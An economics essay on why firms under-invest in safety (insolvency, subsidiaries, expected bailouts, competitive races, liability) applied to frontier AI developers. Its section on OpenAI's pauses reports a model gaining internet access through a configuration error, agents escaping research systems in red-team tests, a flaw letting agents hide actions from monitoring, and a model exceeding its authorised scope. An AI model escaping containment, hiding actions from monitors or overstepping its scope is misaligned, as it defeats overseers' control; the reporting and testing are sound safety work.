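Insolvency has much the same effect as harm that nobody traces, since in both cases the seller expects to pay for only part of the damage. Courts can correct for untraced harm by multiplying damages, but that doesn't work for insolvency, because a company that can't pay $1 billion can't pay $5 billion either. Multiplying damages can even bankrupt a company that could have paid the original amount. If a company has $2 billion and victims trace only one in five of its $1 billion accidents, the court would need to award $5 billion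 for the traced accident, but the company could pay only $2 billion. It would therefore expect to pay an average of $400 million per accident, instead of the $1 billion in damage each one causes.

### When the precaution uses up the company's own money

The calculation so far treats $5 million spent on care as $5 million lost to the owners. In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that the owners bear this cost only if there is no accident. If an accident happens despite the precaution and bankrupts the company, its victims would have taken the $5 million anyway. The owners' limited assets therefore act as a subsidy for care.

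The subsidy is tiny in the chemical example. The accident has a 1% chance of happening despite the precaution, so the precaution effectively costs the owners 99% of $5 million, or $4.95 million. This lowers the threshold from $500 million to $495 million, and the company with $300 million still would not take the precaution.

It matters far more when accidents are common. If the same precaution cut the chance of an accident from 51% to 50%, the owners would effectively pay half its cost, and the threshold would fall to $250 million. A company could even take too much care. If the precaution cost $12 million and still saved only $10 million of expected harm, a company with plenty of money would refuse it. But a company with $700 million would buy it, because it would save the owners $7 million and effectively cost them $6 million.

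*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, following Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that the effect shrinks as the chance of harm falls. It therefore does almost nothing to correct the incentives of a company that might cause a rare catastrophe. The effect also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely. A company with $300 million loses everything whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $500 million, so it has no reason to pay for a sprinkler system that would halve the damage.

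### What else the owners can lose

A bankrupt company's owners usually lose the business as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company also cares about the future profits it would lose if it failed. If the chemical company has $300 million of assets and its future profits are worth another $400 million today, an accident would cost its owners $700 million. The precaution then saves them $7 million, so they buy it.

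This desire to survive can make a company less careful when it is more likely to fail for a reason other than an accident. Suppose there is an even chance that the company will run out of customers before any accident can happen. The precaution then costs $5 million but saves the owners only $3.5 million in expectation, and paying for it leaves the company with less money to get through a bad year. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company whose main risk is commercial failure takes even less care than the simple judgment-proof calculation predicts. If the main risk is a huge lawsuit, the company may take more care than is efficient.

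A young company with large expected profits and heavy current losses could fit either description, depending on which danger worries its managers more.

### Oil wells in Texas

Someone has to seal an oil well when it stops producing, or it may contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Sealing one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Many of the producers who should pay are very small. In Texas around 2000, two-fifths had annual revenue below about $86,000 in 2010 dollars. A producer that size can pump a well until it runs dry and then go out of business, leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

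A Texas law of 2001 made producers buy private cover for environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study the law's effects. From March 2002, the rule applied to each producer when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule first applied to them, and the paper's online appendix shows that producers with different renewal months were similar in size.

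The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry at renewal by about five percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the change:

| Producers | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The number of wells orphaned by departing producers fell from about 16 a month to about three, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small producers but not among large ones, and that the small producers with the worst environmental records left the market. Output from the smallest 80% of producers dropped by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them, and Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

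The figures for orphan wells and violations compare Texas before and after the rule, so other changes could have contributed. But a general improvement in the industry would probably have appeared among large producers too. The theory predicts this pattern if small producers stayed in business partly because they would never pay for their damage.

The evidence is less direct for disasters. A producer knows that its well will run dry one day and that sealing it will cost money, so it doesn't have to judge the chance of something that has never happened.

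Companies can also pass a liability to somebody who can't pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially wells that earn little. They also find that these low-earning wells are particularly likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Wells that change hands produce about as much in later years as other wells but are less likely to be sealed. Some of these sales may happen because the buyer can run an old well more cheaply, but that doesn't explain why the wells are less likely to be sealed.

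### Subsidiaries and toxic waste

A large company can make itself judgment-proof by putting its dangerous work in a separate firm. *Limited liability* means that a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and it usually protects parent companies as well as individual investors. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities encourages companies to split off hazardous stages of production.

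Akey and Appel (2021) tested how much this protection matters in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a priority site costs $43 million on average, and some claims have reached billions, so a subsidiary can easily go bankrupt. Before 1998, some regional federal courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. That year, the Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was directly liable only if it operated the polluting site itself.

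The ruling changed little in regions where courts already took the narrower view, so Akey and Appel used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in the affected regions with plants elsewhere, including plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the affected plants released 5 to 9% more toxic pollution onto the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment didn't change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution.

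The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter. The result is therefore hard to attribute to a regional trend in pollution. The effect is modest, but the study measures only what happened when parents gained some extra protection. The plants still faced environmental regulation, and their own assets were still at risk.

In a later study of chemical companies, each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This correlation may not be causal, because companies with dirtier businesses may have other reasons to build complicated structures. The study of the Supreme Court ruling is better evidence of cause.

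### Expecting a public rescue

A company with enough money to pay for the damage may still expect somebody else to pay. Governments find it hard to promise that they won't rescue an important industry or help the victims of a disaster. Economists call it *charity hazard* when people take less care because they expect that help.

Suppose the chemical company has $600 million, enough to make the $5 million precaution worthwhile. If its owners think there is a 30% chance that the government would pay the bill after an accident, they expect an accident to cost them $420 million instead of $600 million. The precaution then saves them only $4.2 million, so they skip it.

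*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions other kinds of rescue besides bailouts: emergency services that contain the damage, relief payments to victims, and cheap loans or government contracts that help the company recover. These weaken the company's incentive to prevent damage only if it doesn't eventually pay for them. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but the article's brief look at the case suggests they got little help for free.

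The article argues that AI developers have reason to expect a government rescue only if a disaster would be big enough to force a response and the government feels unable to let the industry fail. According to the article, the risks are large enough, and the industry is increasingly seen as critical to the economy and national security. But a disaster could also turn the public and politicians against AI, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned them against nuclear power in the United States. A developer that expects punishment after a disaster has more reason to prevent one. Nobody has yet seen how a government would treat a developer that caused a catastrophe, so managers can assume either rescue or punishment, depending on which suits their plans.

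### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asks whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. It isn't an estimate of the damage AI could do.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass this test easily. In mid-2025 each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. After reporting their results for the first quarter of 2026, the four planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would together spend $20 billion in about ten days.

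Trout thought that $20 billion could bankrupt many of the start-ups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, and was unsure about OpenAI. Both companies have since grown enormously:

| | When Trout wrote | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion | $852 billion in March; about $1.4 trillion sought in September |
| OpenAI's revenue | $3.7 billion in 2024 | Near $70 billion a year in September |
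| Anthropic's revenue | About $2 billion a year | Over $65 billion a year by the end of July |

The recent valuations come from Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The revenue figures come from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both revenue articles cite unnamed sources and project a year's revenue from a shorter period, so their figures are rough. But the growth is so large that Trout's doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic now look out of date.

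A developer with high revenue and a high valuation may still have little cash to pay for damage. OpenAI's projections in 2024 implied it could lose $14 billion in 2026, and a company that spends more than it earns depends on investors to stay in business. Much of what a developer owns is also hard to sell. Its software may be worth little without its researchers, who can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. If the company fails, lenders who hold its chips or buildings as security are generally paid before its victims.

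OpenAI's ability to pay $20 billion therefore depends on what investors would do after the accident. Suppose the company was worth $1.4 trillion and the accident cut that in half. Investors could then put in another $20 billion for about 3% of the company, which many would probably consider a reasonable deal. They would be much less willing if the accident made them expect more lawsuits or led a government to order the company to switch off its best model, because either could destroy the company's remaining value.

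Smaller developers would probably fail the test. In mid-2025, the French company Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million, and the Canadian company Cohere had about $100 million. Even if both had since grown a hundredfold, neither would have annual revenue of $20 billion.

Trout also thought xAI was relatively safe because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. But limited liability protects rich shareholders too, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to save the company or a court took the unusual step of making him pay.

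### Harm in the trillions

Trout concludes that insolvency is a less important distortion in the industry than the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. This surprised him, because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much as they do now if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times.

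He may be right about Altman and Musk, but the thought experiment doesn't show that insolvency is unimportant. A company worth $300 billion already has far more than $20 billion to lose, so making it keep some of that in cash wouldn't much change what an accident would cost its owners. A test of whether insolvency matters would have to involve harm greater than the company's entire value.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that someone could use AI to release an even worse virus. No developer could pay for that, so he proposes making the rest of the industry cover whatever the responsible company can't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil also treats the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for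 all the harm it causes, as the industry's main distortion.

Friedman also mentions Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, but this example supports him less well than the pandemic does. The largest technology companies could probably pay that much, and OpenAI might manage it if investors did not lose confidence. His claim that no developer could pay alone therefore depends on harm in the trillions.

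| Harm | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft | OpenAI or Anthropic | Mistral or Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Could pay easily | Could probably pay | Might fail |
| $20 billion | Could pay | Could probably pay if investors kept funding it | Would probably fail |
| $1 trillion | Could pay only by giving up much of the company's value | Would probably fail | Would fail |

So Trout and Friedman can both be right, because they have harms of different sizes in mind. Whose argument matters more for a developer's behaviour depends on how much of the total expected harm comes from the worst accidents.

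Suppose a developer with $200 billion to lose has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. It could pay in full for the smaller accidents, which are about ten out of every eleven. But they account for only $200 million of expected harm a year, while the larger ones account for $1 billion. Because the developer can pay at most $200 billion for a larger accident, it expects to pay $200 million a year for each kind, or $400 million of the $1.2 billion total. It therefore ignores two-thirds of the expected harm.

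If the larger accident were a hundred times less likely, the developer would expect to pay for about 96% of the harm, and Trout would be right to look elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable estimate of these probabilities, so how serious someone considers the judgment-proof problem in AI will mostly depend on how likely they think the worst accidents are.

The argument about assets does not apply to human extinction, because there would be no court and nobody left to compensate. A developer's managers and owners have a strong reason to prevent extinction because they would die too, but that reason does not grow with the number of other people at risk. Trout suggests that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction where the two have similar causes. If so, developers' ability to pay for smaller catastrophes also matters for preventing extinction.

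The table also assumes that victims can collect the money. They may not be able to if a technology giant develops its models in a thinly funded subsidiary, and the pollution evidence suggests that companies take less care when the law protects the parent. Developers also hire contractors to run dangerous tests, as several did with Irregular, and a specialist contractor probably has far less money than its clients. If courts held only the contractor liable for an escape during testing, victims couldn't collect from the developer. Similarly, a small start-up could build an AI agent on a developer's model and deploy it in a hospital's computer systems. The start-up might have only a few million dollars to lose, which would give it a strong incentive to take risks.

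## Does competition push safety up or down?

In the idealized model, a monopolist and a competitive firm fit the same guard to a chainsaw, so the number of sellers doesn't affect how safe the saw is. Daughety and Reinganum's *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (2016) shows that this result holds only if each saw adds the same expected harm and the cost of making saws safe rises in proportion to the number sold. If either condition fails, competition can make products more or less safe.

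### Research paid for in advance

Safety research, such as inventing the airbag, is a fixed cost, so it is worth more to a firm that expects to sell more. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, firms first spend money on this research, then see one another's designs and decide how much to produce. With more rivals, each firm sells less and so has less reason to pay for the research.

Suppose a research programme costs $700,000 a year and would prevent another $10 of harm per guarded saw. The table uses the earlier demand figures, and each firm chooses how many saws to make given its rivals' output. Sales and margins are those without the research.

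| Firms | Saws each sells | Margin per saw | Gain from its own programme, if rivals have one too | Gain if it pays and rivals copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $100 | $1.03 million | No rivals |
| 3 | 50,000 | $50 | $0.73 million | $0.26 million |
| 9 | 20,000 | $20 | $0.30 million | $0.04 million |

If nobody can copy, a monopolist runs the programme, three firms each run their own, and none of nine firms does.

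Three firms pay for the research partly because it takes sales from rivals. When one firm makes its saw safer, the others respond by making fewer saws, which Daughety and Reinganum call *business-stealing*. Without business-stealing, the research would earn each firm only about $0.5 million, and none would pay for it. But the other firms lose the sales that one firm gains, so the three end up spending $2.1 million on research worth about $1.9 million to buyers and firms combined.

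In the model, adding firms always lowers the safety of each firm's product. Making the products closer substitutes lowers safety at first, then raises it as the incentive to win customers from rivals becomes the stronger effect. Spending on safety can exceed the best level for a market with that many firms, but only if there are at least three.

Firms can compete on safety in this way only if rivals and buyers can see the result. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which nobody outside the firm can observe its safety spending. The business-stealing motive then disappears, and firms spend too little on safety.

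The number of sellers also matters when harm builds up with use. A diner who takes a little of every dish at a buffet risks several different infections, but only a small dose of each. More sellers spread the risk, so each can sensibly take less care. But mercury from different fish adds up, so having more sellers doesn't reduce that danger.

### Thin margins

Competition can also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Suppose buyers can't see whether a saw has a certain guard, and a missing guard has a 5% chance of being discovered each year. Fitting the guard is then worthwhile only if the maker earns at least $50 a saw. In the table, a monopolist earns $100 a saw and three competing firms each earn $50, which is just enough, but nine firms each earn only $20 and would leave the guard out.

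Klein and Leffler would reply that buyers who understand this won't trust a saw that sells for too little, so competition won't push prices low enough to eliminate the margin. That requires buyers to know roughly what a saw that is as safe as claimed must cost, because those who don't will choose the cheapest one.

*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of increased competition. When products become closer substitutes, prices fall and firms have less to lose from a bad reputation. Adding firms also reduces what each has to lose, but each firm sells less, so it saves less by cutting care. More firms can therefore make products safer or less safe.

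### When rivals can copy

If the three saw makers can copy one another's research, a firm that spends $700,000 on it gets back only $260,000. Each waits for the others, and nobody does research that would be worth $1.9 million to everyone combined. The three could solve this by splitting the bill, at about $233,000 each. Nine firms couldn't, because competition would pass most of the benefit on to buyers, leaving each firm to pay $78,000 for a gain of $41,000.

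*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists large upfront costs and the benefit to rivals among the reasons frontier AI developers underinvest in safety research. If a developer spends a year learning to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its competitors may be using it within weeks.

Yet developers do publish some of their safety work, and Anthropic's chief executive wants rivals to copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and match responsible practices. A developer would share its best techniques if it worried about a rival's accident or about being blamed for one, but would keep them secret if it cared about safety only as a way to win customers.

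### Which customer sets the standard

A monopolist that sells one model at one price can get safety wrong even when every buyer is well informed, as *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains. Let P(q, x) be the price at which the firm can sell q units with safety level x. A small improvement in safety raises the firm's revenue by q × ∂P/∂x, which depends on how much the last buyer values the improvement, rather than on the average value to all buyers, which determines their total benefit.

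A monopolist can provide too little safety, as when the maker omitted a guard because occasional users wouldn't pay for it, though loggers would. It can also provide too much if the last buyers are nervous beginners who want a brake that experts don't need. Competition can help if rivals offer different products to different customers. A hospital might want a more cautious AI model than a programmer who is about to cancel a subscription over too many refusals, and a second developer could serve the hospital.

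### The race argument

Many people in AI worry more about the rush to be first than about the number of developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

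Suppose two developers can each release a model now or spend three more months testing it. A developer that releases first takes $4 billion of profit from the other. Each early release also causes $5 billion of expected harm, of which each developer bears $1 billion and outsiders bear $3 billion. The table gives one developer's result.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $0 | −$5 billion |
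| Developer rushes | +$3 billion | −$2 billion |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush, lose $2 billion each and leave outsiders with $6 billion of expected harm. They would wait only if each expected to bear more than $4 billion of the harm from its own early release.

The conclusion holds only if being first is worth a lot. Amodei says the American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If customers can switch easily, a few months' lead should earn only a few months' extra sales. The lead is worth far more if a better model helps its developer build the next one faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice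 as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. But rivals have AI help too, so this doesn't prove that the leader will extend its lead.

For a race to push safety down, precautions must also slow a developer down. Some do, such as holding back a model until tests are complete. A developer can pay for others, for example by hiring more security staff, and a race gives it much less reason to skip those.

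For competition to push safety down, a developer must expect others to bear most of the harm. This is plausible for misuse and for disasters whose damages exceed what the developer could pay, but less plausible for a failure that would make customers distrust the product. A developer that believes a rushed model could kill everyone, including its own staff, also has a strong reason to wait, unless it thinks a less careful rival would build the same model anyway.

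Finally, the developers must be unable to make a binding agreement. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support. Even a lawful agreement would require a way to check that nobody was training a model in secret.

### Anthropic drops a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to use as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

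This is the best evidence for the race argument, because the new policy makes caution depend on how close the competition is. Customer demand is a poor explanation for the change, since few customers would have gained from a weaker promise. Legal risk gives a company some reason to withdraw a public promise it might break, but it doesn't explain why the new policy refers to competitors.

The change doesn't prove that Anthropic put revenue first. A company might adopt the same policy because it sincerely believed the world would be more dangerous if a careless rival took the lead. The two motives would lead to different choices only if falling behind was profitable or staying ahead was clearly dangerous, and readers can't tell from the policy's wording which motive Anthropic would follow then.

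### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

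The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

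Legal exposure probably explains much of these pauses. Both came soon after an incident, and if OpenAI had kept training with the same weaknesses, its agents might have broken into more organisations that could sue. Altman's own alarm may also have mattered. He said he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally", and that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare. We can't tell from the record which mattered more, because either motive would have led OpenAI to stop the training. The September pause also probably gave up little of any lead, because it lasted 11 days and the gap between American developers is usually a few months.

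Pressure from customers better explains a decision that became public on 28 September. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A bank that buys an agent to check invoices doesn't want it to start moving money. Buyers would notice this danger and pay to avoid it, so ordinary market pressure could have led OpenAI to hold the model back. Regulators' interest in OpenAI after Hugging Face was another reason to do so. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale already, so it lost less by holding back the update than a developer with nothing else to offer would have.

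### The call to slow together

Amodei's September essay proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed a model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

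The race argument implies that developers would call for coordination. In the example with two developers, each would rush on its own but would prefer a rule that made both wait. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

A company that wanted to keep out new competitors might make the same proposal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden young companies much more than Anthropic. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's later proposal for a law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the rules would start to apply to a new company just as it became a serious competitor.

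The replies are weak evidence, since agreeing in public requires almost nothing of a company. Within days, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. The matching promise on evaluators was more substantial and is an example of one developer copying another's safety practice. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. If so, competition helped spread the commitment but also kept both companies from fully carrying it out.

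Amodei credits the spread of good practices largely to competition for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. His account fits the idea that skilled employees can press for precautions that customers won't pay for. But he is an interested party, and thezvi worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

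### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

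The race argument would lead us to expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days from a company that thinks a long wait is right but doesn't want to wait alone. The six-week delay is harder to explain this way, because no incident forced it and, if rivals really are only a few months behind, it gives up a noticeable part of Anthropic's lead.

The developers' beliefs are a plausible explanation. Amodei says AI has advanced much faster since the summer, and some staff at rival companies share his fears. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao has compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction and called on developers to coordinate a slowdown.

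Expected regulation is also a plausible explanation. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A developer that expects a law loses less by adopting the rules early, and it can show legislators that its preferred version works. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

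Investors didn't obviously object to the delay. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence, since other news may have caused it, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish a company whenever it slows down.

Outsiders also can't see how much Anthropic gave up. If the company would have missed its November start anyway, it gave up little by delaying. Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety work isn't far enough along by January. If he extended it after a rival had released a better model, Anthropic would be giving up much more, and that would be a much clearer sign that it was willing to lose business for safety.

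## Can liability, insurance and private certification replace a missing condition?

Courts, insurers and certifiers may push a seller towards safety when its customers don't. A court can make the seller pay for harm its customers ignored, an insurer can charge it every year for the risk of a disaster, and a certifier can examine what buyers can't see. Each can make up for the absence of some of the six conditions, but each has its own requirements.

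| Substitute | What it can make up for | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Buyers who can't judge safety, sellers with no repeat business, and victims who aren't buyers | Harm that victims can trace, and a seller that still exists and can pay |
| Insurance | Harm that is late or rare and, up to the limit of the policy, a seller that can't pay | Liability to insure against, and an insurer that can measure the risk |
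| Certification | Buyers who can't judge safety | An honest certifier, and customers, insurers or courts that act on the result |

### Shavell's four tests

Liability and regulation can aim at the same level of care. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell uses four tests to judge which is more likely to achieve it.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. A saw maker usually knows better than an official what a guard costs and how people use its saws. Liability leaves the choice to the maker, while a single rule for all saws would require a guard on some that don't need one. But an official may know more about a danger that takes expensive research to understand, such as a toxic chemical.

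The second test is whether the injurer could pay for the harm, and the third is whether anyone would sue. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. The last test is administrative cost. Courts act only after something has gone wrong, but a regulator also has to check firms that cause no harm. If inspecting 1,000 firms costs $20,000 per firm each year, inspections cost $20 million a year. If the same firms cause ten accidents a year and each costs $500,000 to litigate, lawsuits cost $5 million a year.

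Liability usually makes better use than regulation of what private parties know about their own risks, and it usually costs less to administer, but it works less well when those who cause harm can't pay for it or may escape a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that the best policy often combines the two.

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. Liability usually costs less to administer, but the difference is smaller here because a regulator would have only a few firms to inspect. Whether victims can sue and whether developers can pay depend on the harm. A user harmed by a model's medical advice has a transcript and can sue a company with billions of dollars. A hospital attacked by a criminal may not know which model the criminal used, and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

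### Does product liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add beyond what customers and regulators already demand. For example, electronic stability control helps prevent skids, and carmakers fitted it before American law required it, apparently because buyers wanted it. The threat of lawsuits might have had the same effect, but it wasn't needed.

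Some evidence on whether liability makes products safer comes from industries where litigation grew quickly. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than it had before courts adopted strict liability. A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable benefit from the growth of lawsuits against carmakers, and research on childhood vaccines also found no benefit from litigation.

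Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Polinsky and Shavell compare the system to a cash machine that charges a $100 fee to withdraw $100.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this evidence is far too weak to justify giving up a whole body of law. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell don't examine markets and regulators as sceptically as they examine courts. Customers may stop buying a dangerous product only after it has hurt many people. Defective Firestone tyres, for instance, probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall.

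Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that the other pressures would stay intact without lawsuits, because lawsuits produce news stories and alert regulators. They add that if courts and regulators duplicate each other's work, that is as much a reason to abolish the regulators as the lawsuits. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave designers no clear direction.

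Replying to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell say they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They point out that the critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents, and that nobody can call the case for liability easy without counting its cost. They give little weight to interviews with executives because these don't measure accidents.

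The point about cost is a good one, and Goldberg and Zipursky don't answer it. But the accident studies mostly measure what happened when courts made existing liability stricter, so they can't show what would happen without any liability.

Suppose buyers can't tell whether a chainsaw has the $25 guard. With no liability, makers leave it off. Under a negligence rule they fit it, which prevents $100 of harm per saw. If courts then switch to strict liability and lawsuits cost nothing, makers still fit the guard and leave off the $60 brake, because the brake costs more than the harm it would prevent. A study of the switch would find no effect on accidents, even though liability is the only reason the saws have guards.

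Polinsky and Shavell find this kind of explanation implausible. They argue that if the negligence rule had made firms more careful, a stricter rule should have made them more careful still. That follows only if firms were still failing to take some worthwhile precautions under the negligence rule. This may have been true of cars and aircraft, but the studies don't establish it.

Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right about cars, their argument gives little reason to exempt AI developers from liability. It relies on regulation as well as customers to keep products safe, and the United States has few binding safety rules for frontier AI. It also leaves out harm to strangers, for which they think the case for liability is stronger.

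### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994, the US Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from most product liability suits once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), studied the effect of removing liability by examining what happened as individual aircraft passed that age.

Aircraft became less likely to have an accident once their makers no longer faced lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok also examined the behavior of pilots and owners, and concluded that both groups took more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss.

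This is good evidence that liability can make users more careless, but weaker evidence about its effect on manufacturers. A manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft it built 18 years ago, and when it designs a new one, it still faces 18 years of possible lawsuits. At an 8% discount rate, a dollar of damages due after that period is worth at most 25 cents today. The law therefore left in place most of the incentive to design safe aircraft.

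Pilots are also unusual users because they have a great deal of control over whether they crash, and they may die if they do. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has some control over the outcome, since they can check the answer with a doctor. If a criminal uses AI to empty a stranger's bank account, the victim has much less control, and the possibility of compensation from a developer they have never heard of won't make them careless.

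Liability can also affect safety through prices. Another study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that strict liability increased small-aircraft accidents because it reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. AI could have a similar problem if liability made a well-guarded model so expensive that customers switched to a free one without safeguards.

### When liability discourages testing

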